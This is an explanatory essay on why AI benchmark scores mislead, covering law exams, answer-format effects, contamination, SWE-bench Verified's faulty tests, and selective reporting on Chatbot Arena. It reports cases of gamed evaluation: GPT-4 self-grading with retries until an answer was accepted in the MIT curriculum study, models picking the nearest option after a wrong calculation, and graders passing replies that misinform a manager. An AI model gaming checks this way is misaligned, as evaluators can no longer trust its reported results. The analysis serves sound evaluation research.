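Newer models do far better on multiple-choice law exams. Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each missed between 13 and 23 of 200 bar exam questions, for scores of at least 88%. Descrybe was promoting a competing product, so it had no reason to overstate their scores. GPT-5 scored 98.8% on 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, according to *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026).

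AI models have also improved on written exams. Law professors at the University of Maryland have given OpenAI models their final exams and graded the answers on the same curve as their students'. GPT-4-turbo's grades ranged from B+ to D. In spring 2025, the newer o3 model got three A+s and nothing lower than a B, as TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025) reports. It got one of its lowest grades in administrative law because its training data did not include a Supreme Court decision that had overruled a central precedent, and another in secured transactions because the professors had forgotten to give it part of the instructions.

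The professors repeated the exercise a year later with GPT-5.5, which got two A+s, a B+ and grades in the A range on the other exams. They saw no clear gain over o3 and suggested that progress on law exams might be leveling off, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026). They acknowledge that eight exams are too few to establish this. The grading scale also leaves little room to show improvement, since a model that already gets A+s cannot get a higher grade.

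A comparison from India suggests that a model's rank can still depend on which part of an exam a tester chooses. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) compared models with the top human scorers on several law exams. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top scorers' historical average on every objective exam, by about 25 points on one exam for senior judges. Five graders who didn't know which answers were human then marked written papers from the exam for lawyers seeking to file cases in India's Supreme Court. Across three papers, all five gave the top human candidate a higher total than Gemini, by margins of 9 to 50 marks, but three of the five preferred Gemini on the paper about advocacy and ethics.

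GPT-4's results showed the same pattern. Compared with people who passed the bar exam, it ranked at the 69th percentile on multiple choice and the 15th on written work. A person who ranked that high on multiple choice would be very unlikely to rank that low on written work. The inference view predicts this gap, which a single overall percentile hides. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) still found a wide gap when it tested models on a Polish exam for people who rule on appeals. GPT-4.1 answered up to 88.4% of the test questions correctly when it could look up legal sources, but the models averaged under 40% for the legal substance of their written rulings. GPT-4.1 is much older than GPT-5.5, and the Maryland grades suggest that models' written legal work has improved considerably since.

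### How the format of a question changes the score

An exam's format can help a model and a person by different amounts. Most experiments on this use multiple-choice questions, because testers can change the answer options without changing the legal or medical problem.

One simple change is to shuffle the answer options. In 2023, Pouya Pezeshkpour and Estevam Hruschka tested GPT-4 and other models and found gaps of 13 to 75 points between the best and worst possible orders. This effect has nearly disappeared for strong models on ordinary exams. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* reports that GPT-5's accuracy went from 98.8% to 98.7% when the options were shuffled. The leading models in that study changed their answers on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions. Small models changed 25% to 30%, but about as often from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so they seem to have been unsure of the answers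 rather than drawn to a particular position. *Maya a1* (2026) found that a mid-sized model, Gemma 4 31B, changed at most 2.4% of its answers on three small sets of questions with three to five options.

The order of options can matter more when the list is longer. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) tested models that choose from a list of options, such as links on a web page or tools to use. Reordering four options made little difference, but many of the models lost a lot of accuracy when ten were reordered. A model with 27 billion parameters lost only about three points less than one with 2.2 billion. A score on a four-option exam is therefore weak evidence of how consistently a model will choose among hundreds of tools.

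Shuffling also cannot remove clues in the options themselves. To detect such clues, researchers hide the question and ask the model to choose from the options alone. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested three models this way on 400 legal questions, putting the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. The models' success barely depended on the position, so something in the wording revealed the answer. A correct option might be more carefully qualified than the others. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that models that reason at length before answering also beat chance without seeing the question. Longer reasoning hardly helped them when the question was hidden but helped more when they could see it, which is some evidence that models use the extra reasoning mostly to work on the problem itself.

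Removing the options altogether has a much larger effect. *From Small to Large* (2026) gave 12 models 2,576 medical exam questions, first with options and then without, and average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The named models are mostly small ones that anyone can download, and the options had made them look closer to larger models than they were. Stronger models lose less. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) asked chatbots about the news, and GPT-4o mini scored 21.3 points higher with options than without, compared with 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro. But the gap can still be large for a strong model in some languages, such as 32 points for GPT-5 in Arabic.

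When a calculation question is multiple choice, a model can get the calculation wrong and still choose the right answer. Suppose a model works out a tax bill of $4,310 when the right answer is $4,850. If the options are $1,200, $2,600, $4,850 and $9,000, it can pick the nearest and get full marks. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) found leading models doing this. In the clearest cases, a model wrote that its result was not among the options and then chose the closest one.

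Even the number of answer options affects a model's score. University entrance exams in Sri Lanka offer five. When *SinhalaMMLU* (2025) randomly removed one wrong option from each question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 6.0 points and GPT-4o gained 5.5. Better odds of guessing correctly cannot explain all of that, because a model that guessed every answer would gain only five points, going from 20% to 25%, and one that knew some answers would gain less. The models had probably been choosing some of the removed options.

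Researchers simplify the unusual format of some exams for convenience. On the Japanese bar exam, candidates must judge several connected statements together. Some AI systems had done well by judging the statements one at a time, which is a different test. *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (2026) reports the first model to pass in the original format with the official scoring. The study covered only the short-answer part and left the written part for later work.

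These experiments show that multiple choice can exaggerate what a model knows. It is less clear whether it also exaggerates how a model compares with people, because people eliminate options and make lucky guesses too. In Kang and colleagues' experiment on image questions, people lost almost as much accuracy as models did when the answers became harder to guess. To find out whether the same is true in medicine or law, testers would need to give people both versions of the exam as well.

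Exam writers can still use multiple choice. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared five formats across 27 models and 15 benchmarks. Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to how well models performed without options, provided the models reasoned before seeing the options. Testers can arrange this by showing the question first and the options afterwards.

Instructions can matter as much as the format. Martínez gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice part of the bar exam in two more ways. In one, he wrote only "Please answer the following question", followed by the question and options. In the other, he told the model that it was taking the bar exam, specified the form of the answer and included worked examples. Accuracy was 70.9% with the bare prompt and 79.5% with the full one, which correspond to the 64th and 87th percentiles among first-time takers. Human test takers already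 know which exam they are taking, so giving the model some explanation is fair, but it is hard to say how much becomes coaching.

Testers now also set how long a model reasons. In Lin's experiment, a higher setting raised scores on open-ended exams by up to 14% of full marks. The Maryland professors used a higher setting for GPT-5.5 than for o3 but saw no clear gain.

### The human parity claims of 2018

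Two well-known announcements in 2018 had similar problems in how they compared AI with people. In March, Microsoft researchers reported that their system had reached "human parity" in translating news from Chinese to English. Bilingual raters had scored translated sentences from 0 to 100, and the system's scores did not differ statistically significantly from those of professional translators.

Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk tested this claim the same year in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* They asked professional translators to choose between Microsoft's translation and a human one. When the raters judged how well single sentences conveyed the meaning, they preferred the machine 50% of the time and the human 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. When they saw whole articles, they preferred the human 52% of the time and the machine 37%. Some mistakes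 are visible only across sentences, such as giving the same product a different name each time it appears. The raters preferred the human translation for fluency even when they saw only single sentences.

*Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), by Antonio Toral and colleagues, reports another problem with the test. Part of the Chinese text had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler and easier to translate back. When the researchers used only articles originally written in Chinese, the human translators did better than the machine. Microsoft's raters had correctly judged the sentences they saw, but the test kept them from seeing much of what makes a professional translator better.

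The other claim was about reading. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, contains questions about short passages from Wikipedia, and every answer is a phrase from the passage. In January 2018, programs from Alibaba and Microsoft gave exactly the expected phrase about 82.4% and 82.7% of the time, compared with 82.3% for people. Alibaba called this a milestone and said machines had surpassed people in reading comprehension.

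The human figure measured how often crowd workers selected the same words as one another. Someone who understood the passage but included an extra word or two could be marked wrong. On a second measure, which gives partial credit for overlapping phrases, people still led by about 91% to 89%.

Robin Jia and Percy Liang had already shown in 2017 how shallow the programs' reading could be. They added a distracting sentence to each passage without changing the correct answer. One question asked for the name of a quarterback who was 38 in a certain Super Bowl. After they added a sentence about a different quarterback in an invented "Champ Bowl", a program that had answered correctly gave the new name. Across 16 programs, the average score, with partial credit, fell from 75% to 36%. The added sentences also distracted people, but much less.

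In 2018, Pranav Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang released a version of SQuAD with more than 50,000 questions whose answers were not in the passage, so a program had to recognize when to give no answer. A strong program that scored 86% on the old version scored 66% on the new one. Within about a year, programs had passed the human score on the new version too. The drop to 66% therefore did not show a lasting limit, although the 2018 claim was still wrong about reading in general.

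### The MIT curriculum paper

In June 2023, three months after the bar exam announcement, a preprint called *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* described a set of 4,550 questions from the problem sets and exams of the courses MIT requires for degrees in mathematics and in electrical engineering and computer science (EECS). It reported that GPT-4, with the right prompts, correctly solved every question in a test sample that excluded questions with images. Many people took this to mean that GPT-4 could earn an MIT degree.

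Three MIT students, Raunak Chowdhuri, Neil Deshmukh and David Koplow, examined the test questions and code and published a response titled *No, GPT4 can't ace MIT*. They found that about 4% of the questions were impossible to answer, so a perfect score could not have been achieved honestly. Some of these questions depended on missing information, and others were not really questions.

The students identified two main causes. First, the prompts included solved examples that software had chosen for their similarity to the test question. Some were nearly identical to it, so the prompt effectively gave GPT-4 the answer. Second, GPT-4 graded its own answers against the official solution, and if it marked an answer wrong, the software tried different prompts until it marked one right. A student allowed to resubmit answers to a four-option question until one was accepted would also get a perfect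 score. GPT-4 could also make grading mistakes, and because the software stopped at the first answer marked right, it kept wrong answers that were marked right but retried right answers that were marked wrong.

None of this shows how GPT-4 would have done on a fair version of the test. The model had passed the bar exam under much better conditions, and it could solve some university mathematics problems. One of the researchers soon withdrew the preprint, saying the team did not have permission to release the course material.

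## Whether models had already seen the test questions

In the MIT test, some of the prompts contained the answers. More often, the answers are in the model's training data, and the people who later test the model cannot tell.

### How contamination raises a score

In the simplest case, someone posts a benchmark on the web, and the software that gathers training text collects it. BIG-Bench, a large set of language tasks, has a marker in every file so that developers can filter the files out. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) reports that they ended up in GPT-4's training data anyway. Paraphrases are harder to filter, because a question with new names and numbers no longer matches the original text. When a benchmark is made from public software, later versions of that software include the solutions. A company can also get the questions by agreement,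 as OpenAI did with most of FrontierMath.

Suppose a model has memorized a share *c* of a benchmark's questions and gets all of those right, and its accuracy on the rest is *a*. Its score is

*s* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*

On a 500-question test with *c* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.6, the model gets the 100 memorized questions right, plus 60% of the other 400, which is 240. It scores 340 out of 500, or 68%, which is eight percentage points more than it would on new questions of the same difficulty.

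The inflation is *c*(1 − *a*), so it shrinks as models improve. A model with *a* = 0.9 would have answered most of the memorized questions correctly anyway, so memorizing the same 20% of the test adds only two points to its score. If Alder's tax model had memorized a fifth of TaxCheck, its score of 86% would correspond to 82.5% on new questions.

Two models that have memorized the same share of the questions still rank in the same order, though the gap between their scores narrows. The order can change when the shares differ. For example, the model above, which scored 68%, would beat a better model that had memorized nothing and scored 65%.

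In practice, memorization can be partial. A model may remember which file a bug was in and still have to write the fix. Researchers can't look up *c*, so they have tried four main ways of detecting contamination.

### Searching the training data

A developer can search its own training data for the test questions. For GPT-4, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols, picked three random strings of 50 characters from each question, and counted the question as contaminated if any string appeared in the training data. It then recalculated the score without those questions. AI Snake Oil called the method brittle because it would miss a question whose names and numbers had changed. Software that compares meaning would catch more of these, but someone would have to decide how similar two passages must be to count as a match.

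In a 2024 study, Riddell, Ni and Cohan measured how similar the problems in two older coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, were to models' training data. Models did far better on the most similar problems than on the least similar, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%, according to Ganhotra (2026) in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. Some of that gap may arise because problems that appear all over the web are probably also more routine.

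Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data for test questions because most developers keep that data secret. They can instead check whether the model assigns an unusually high probability to a question's exact wording, which would suggest that the question was in its training data. But *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) notes that most commercial models do not provide those probabilities.

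### Old and new programming problems

GPT-4's training data ended, with small exceptions, in September 2021, so researchers could compare its performance on problems from before and after that date. In the best-known comparison, which used easy problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests, GPT-4 solved all ten old problems and none of the ten new ones. Narayanan and Kapoor report in their AI Snake Oil essay that GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before September 5, 2021, and none from after September 12. Given only a problem's title, it also produced a link to the right contest, although it had no internet access. OpenAI's own published Codeforces result was not inflated by problems the model had already seen, because OpenAI had tested GPT-4 on recent problems, where it did very badly.

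A few dozen problems are too few to rule out that the newer ones were harder. Roberts and colleagues collected 8,116 Codeforces problems, 1,378 of them from after the cutoff, and counted how often each one's name or number appeared on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. For problems from before the cutoff, GPT-4 did better on those that appeared more often, even after allowing for difficulty. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the count raised the odds of passing a test by 4.5%. They found no such effect for problems from after the cutoff. On Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles, the same rise in the count raised the odds by 47.8% for puzzles from before the cutoff, and GPT-4 solved none of the 70 or so newer ones.

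GPT-4 was not relying on memory alone, since on Codeforces it did better on easier problems in both periods, as human programmers do. Roberts and colleagues accept that some unmeasured difference between old and new problems may have affected the results. Their method works only when questions are released over several years, which rules out most benchmarks because their questions are released all at once.

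Newer models have done very well on new problems. In September 2025, OpenAI's models solved all 12 new problems of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, 11 on the first try and the hardest on the ninth. The best human team solved 11. According to Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had not trained any model specifically for the contest.

### A second set of arithmetic problems

Another method is to write a new test that closely matches the old one. GSM8k is a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, paid people to write a private counterpart, GSM1k, without help from AI. A second person solved each problem, and the team discarded those where the answers differed. The team also matched the problems to GSM8k in number of steps and size of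 answers, which left 1,205 problems.

The team used three checks to see whether the new problems matched the old ones. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models from before GSM8k's release did about equally well on both sets.

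Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8k. Nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, while the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or no drop. Models that assigned higher probability to the wording of GSM8k tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorized it. But Phi-2, a small model whose accuracy fell by 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems.

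The leading models may have had cleaner training data, or they may have reasoned well enough to solve the problems without relying on memorized answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for its largest model alone. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because, by the formula above, memorizing a fifth of the test adds only one point to the score of a model that can solve 95% of new problems. A steady score on an easy test doesn't show that the model never saw the questions.

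### Changing names and wording

New problems are expensive to write, so some researchers alter old ones. A mathematics test can store each question as a template and fill in different numbers every time, but that produces only slight variations on the same problems.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark in which a model receives a bug report and a real program's code and must fix the bug. They reworded the reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. The share of tasks solved then fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across the four models they tested. Rewording the reports alone made almost no difference. Renaming had the largest effect, a drop of 6.0 to 7.4 points in the three models on which they tested it separately.

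The changes might have made the tasks harder even for a model that had never seen them. To test this, Chen and colleagues made the same changes to 110 tasks created after the release of one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the changes. This supports the memory explanation, but the check is small, because a loss in proportion to the model's loss on the old tasks would have been only four or five tasks.

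Some of the knowledge the models could no longer use would also be useful at work. A programmer who knows Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, finds a bug in it faster than one who must first learn what everything is called. On one Django task, a model took 217 steps after the changes, up from 37, but submitted the same fix.

### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 public software projects. Each task comes from a bug report or request that the project's developers had already resolved. A model's fix passes if it satisfies the project's own tests, which the model cannot see.

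OpenAI thought these tasks made models look less capable than they were. For *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, with three people on each. They flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject correct fixes. OpenAI discarded every task that any reviewer considered seriously faulty and released a set of 500. Its GPT-4o model scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the discarded tasks had probably been unfair as well as hard. OpenAI also warned that because the tasks came from public code, models had probably seen them in training.

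Scores rose quickly. By mid-2025 the best were above 70%, and in the six months before February 2026 the record went from 74.9% to 80.9%. (The figure of nearly 100% in The Decoder's account of the Stanford survey does not fit these scores and may be on a different scale.)

Aleithan and colleagues (2024) found leaked solutions in the test tasks themselves. Of the original SWE-bench tasks that one AI agent had apparently solved, 32.67% gave away the solution in the bug report or its comments, and 31.08% had tests too weak to show that the fix worked. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a task with a leaked solution can still be a fair test for a company whose own bug reports include suggested fixes. It is a bad test of whether a model can work out a fix from an ordinary report.

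Models had seen other solutions during training. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave models a bug report and the project's name, but none of its code, and asked which file needed fixing. The models named the correct file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% on popular projects outside SWE-bench. Models can name the file that often from clues in the report and general knowledge of a famous project, so only the difference between the two rates suggests that they had memorized SWE-bench in particular.

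On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests checked for things the description had left out. For example, one task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

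These percentages apply only to tasks that were difficult for o3. They amount to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. That is more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI estimated in an earlier review. If no model could solve those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the record was already 80.9%. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

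OpenAI's second reason was contamination. Its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this setting in about version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorized information, with up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced details of some official fixes, and Gemini did so when given only a task's ID. Because GPT-5 had access to the fixes, OpenAI used a further model to check that its prompts didn't reveal them.

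The models had clearly seen some of the tasks. OpenAI did not say how many, and the examples it published were among the most striking. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. That is plausible for the last few points of improvement, when few fair tasks remained unsolved, but the audit did not measure how much exposure raised scores.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because it had found fewer signs of contamination there. The best score on the benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. When Dan and colleagues repaired the benchmark that autumn, they found that overlong lists of requirements often transcribed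 the official fix, giving away the answer. Tasks can also be unfair because they explain too little.

Developers now mention possible memorization in small print beside their coding scores, as OpenAI did when it announced GPT-5.5 and Anthropic did when it announced Claude Opus 4.7. Ganhotra objects that the companies still publish the scores, and that OpenAI has not released its verdicts on individual tasks, which would let others check its audits.

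### Faulty questions in other benchmarks

Other benchmarks have similar faults. For *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks, with rates from 13.2% in mathematics to over 40% in medicine and AI safety. Removing the faulty tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests work at a command line. It also changed the ranking of models.

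The agent makes mistakes, so 25.7% is a rough estimate. On Terminal-Bench 2, an earlier version of the underlying model found 14 of the 21 faults the benchmark's maintainers had identified independently. Only 58.3% of its findings matched the maintainers' list, although that list was incomplete. If the agent sometimes mistakes a hard task for a faulty one, removing the tasks it flags would also make the benchmark easier.

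An error in grading code can give a capable model a very low score. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) examined a set of 96 tax cases whose grading software deleted decimal points, so it read an answer of $259,487.13 as $25,948,713 and marked it wrong. When they fixed the error and regraded the same answers, the share accepted rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models. In another tax benchmark, 27 of the 300 official answers were wrong because the program that produced them had skipped an instruction to replace negative amounts with zero.

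Faults in a benchmark can also raise scores. In an office-work benchmark that Xiao and Cai checked, a reply could misinform a manager about whether the budget was sufficient and still get full marks, because the grader checked only for the correct totals. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the project's developers changed for the original fix, so a model's fix can pass even if it breaks something else, as *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains. *SWE-ABS* (2026) applied stricter tests and found that one in five fixes that had passed were wrong.

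### Scores and rankings

Models can score lower on a new test even when the old one was not contaminated. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet and a smaller benchmark, CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on ImageNet and by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10. Years of tuning models to the same test images could have inflated the old scores, even if no model had trained on those images.

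However, the models stayed in almost the same order, and the better ones lost less. On ImageNet, the relationship was approximately

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

with both in percentage points. A model that scored 70% on the old images would score about 57.5% on the new ones, and a model that scored 80% would score about 68.6%, so a ten-point lead grew to 11. If the later models had owed their gains to tuning on the old images, they should have lost more than the earlier ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of the images they had collected, accuracy returned almost to its original level. This is why the checks with human volunteers were so important for GSM1k.

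Rankings of language models are less secure, as Moritz Hardt warned. Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on the older test, while others scored no lower, so a small lead on the older test could disappear. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4-mini was 2.2 points ahead of GPT-5.1 on the original tasks but 0.6 points behind on the altered ones. DeepSeek-v4-Flash was far ahead of both models on both sets of tasks.

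### How much progress contamination can explain

Newer models do much better than older ones on new questions, as the contest results show. If progress came mostly from models having already seen the test questions, the newer ones would do no better.

SWE-bench Verified scores allow a rough estimate of how much of a rise contamination could explain. GPT-4o scored 33.2% in August 2024, and the record in February 2026 was 80.9%. If contamination added nothing to the first score and 14.4 points to the second, the later model would still have scored 66.5% without it, twice GPT-4o's score. The 14.4 points is the largest drop Chen and colleagues measured after changing tasks, and it came from 300 tasks chosen for strong signs of leakage. The later model's score without contamination could be lower than 66.5%, because none of the four models they tested was the record holder and a model may still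 recognize a changed task. It could also be higher, because faulty tests were rejecting correct fixes.

Some of the rise also came from better scaffolds. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on a smaller version of the benchmark with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one.

Contamination could much more easily explain the last part of the rise, from 74.9% to 80.9%. That six-point increase is no larger than the smallest loss in Chen and colleagues' experiment, so on its own it is weak evidence that models had become better programmers.

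## How choosing which results to publish inflates them

If a company tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best result, that result will usually be partly due to luck. The score can therefore be too high even if the model has never seen the questions.

### The best of several equal models

Suppose Alder, the invented tax-software company, trains ten versions of its model and runs each on a 500-question test. The versions are equally good, and each would get 70% right on an endless supply of such questions. On any particular 500, a version will do a little better or worse. The standard deviation of its score is

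*σ* = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.0205

or about 2.05 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a standard bell curve averages 1.54. If the ten scores vary independently, Alder can therefore expect a best score of 70 + 2.05 × 1.54, or about 73.2%, although no version is better than the others.

In practice the scores don't vary independently, because versions of one model tend to miss the same questions. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the scores of any two versions. The score of version *i* is then

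*s*ᵢ = *μ* + *σ*√*ρ* · *Z* + *σ*√(1 − *ρ*) · *ε*ᵢ

where *μ* is the true accuracy, *Z* is luck that all the versions share, such as an easy set of questions, and *ε*ᵢ is luck that belongs to one version. Picking the best version cannot improve *Z*, which is the same for all of them. The expected gain comes only from the last term:

gain = *σ*√(1 − *ρ*) · *m*ₖ

where *m*ₖ is the average maximum of *k* standard normal draws. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, the gain is 2.05 × 0.71 × 1.54, or about 2.2 points.

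| Versions tested | Gain if independent | Gain if *ρ* = 0.5 | Gain if *ρ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 points | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 27 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

The gain grows slowly with the number of versions, and a test with four times as many questions would halve it. The gain disappears when someone runs the chosen version on new questions, where that version should score about 70% again.

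Real versions are rarely equally accurate, so part of the top scorer's lead may be genuine. Suppose the versions' true accuracies also have a standard deviation of 2.05 points, and their luck is independent. The top scorer of ten would then score about 4.5 points above the average version, and would keep about half of that lead on a new test. A reader who sees only the top score cannot tell how much of the lead is luck.

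A company can also get several scores from one model by testing it more than once. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia et al., 2026) tested leading models daily on a set of about 100 everyday tasks during the second half of August 2026. The top three, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, often swapped places. Any of their developers could have chosen to publish the result from a day when its model did well.

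### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, ranks chatbots by popular vote. Visitors type a prompt, read replies from two unnamed chatbots and pick the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the gap between two chatbots' scores to predict how often one will beat the other. A chatbot with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes.

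In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million of these contests and 243 models. Most of the team worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They found that the site let some companies test unreleased versions under false names and publish a score only for the version they released. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested from January to March 2025 and ten that Google tested. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate ranking for image tasks. The team found none from academic labs.

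The paper gives two inconsistent estimates of how much this helped. In one passage, testing ten versions raises the best score by about 100 points; in another, testing 20 raises it by about 50. The first figure may come from an earlier draft. The site's operators criticized that draft's simulation in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, objecting that it drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The width greatly affects the gain. By the formula above, a gain of 50 points from 20 versions requires their scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points.

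In a live test, the researchers also submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Then they submitted two different versions of a larger model that had both looked like good candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference between them is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that publishes the higher of two scores benefits from that noise. LMArena estimates that picking the best of 50 tests adds about 11 points when a model has 3,000 votes. This looks reasonable. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the best of 50 draws averages 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, or about 14 points. An 11-point lead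 corresponds to winning 51.6% of votes.

The gain also shrinks after release, because the site keeps collecting votes. If the site combines old and new votes, another 3,000 would cut an 11-point gain to about 5.5 points. The operators promised that if more than ten models had been in private testing at once, they would mark a score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes.

In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, the site's operators argue that the researchers had confused picking a lucky version, which is a bias, with picking a better one, which is the purpose of a benchmark. The software developer Simon Willison found the site's reply disappointing because it did not address the incentive companies have to build models for the site's voters when they can test dozens of versions and hide the losing scores. The public also loses useful information about how often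 their models fail.

The operators are probably right that luck alone adds little, but a few points can change the order of closely matched models. The larger gains come from versions that visitors really prefer, and those versions may be no better at anything else. Private testing also gives a company more of the site's data. When Cohere went from one version to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues found that training a model on data from the site raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9% and did little for other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

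### The Llama 4 launch

Meta's 27 private versions preceded the launch of its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Willison's *Llama 4* quotes the launch announcement, which reported that an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick scored 1417 on the site, putting it in second place. The version that people could download was a different model, and it ranked 32nd when the site's operators added it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

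The operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the first model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and they changed their rules afterwards. Meta's announcement included the word "experimental", but few readers would have understood from that word that the model that earned the score was not available to them.

The 32nd place was misleading too. The Decoder points out that the gaps between models were often tiny and that the ranking put older Qwen 2.5 models above Anthropic's widely used Claude Sonnet 3.7. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks the model 15th of 101 at its release on an index that combines many benchmarks. That is a respectable result, but the announcement had made the model look like one of the best.

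Yann LeCun later admitted to the Financial Times that Meta had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. If a company reports its best coding model's score on the coding test and its best chat model's score on the chat test, the table of results describes a model that nobody can use.

### How many hidden tries a lead can survive

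Outsiders rarely know how many versions a company tried, so they can't subtract the gain from picking the best one. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead calculate how many hidden versions a company could have tested before its published lead stopped being convincing evidence that any of them was better than the rival.

They start from the worst case, in which every hidden version is exactly as good as the rival. The chance that the best of *k* versions still leads by more than *m* is

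P(lead > *m*) = E[1 − Φ((*m* − *G*) / √(1 − *ρ*))ᵏ]

with scores measured in standard deviations. *G* is the luck that all the versions share in the comparison with the rival, and Φ gives the chance that one version's own luck leaves its lead below *m*. Raising this to the power *k* gives the chance that all the leads stay below *m*, and subtracting from one gives the chance that at least one exceeds it. E means averaging over the possible values of *G*.

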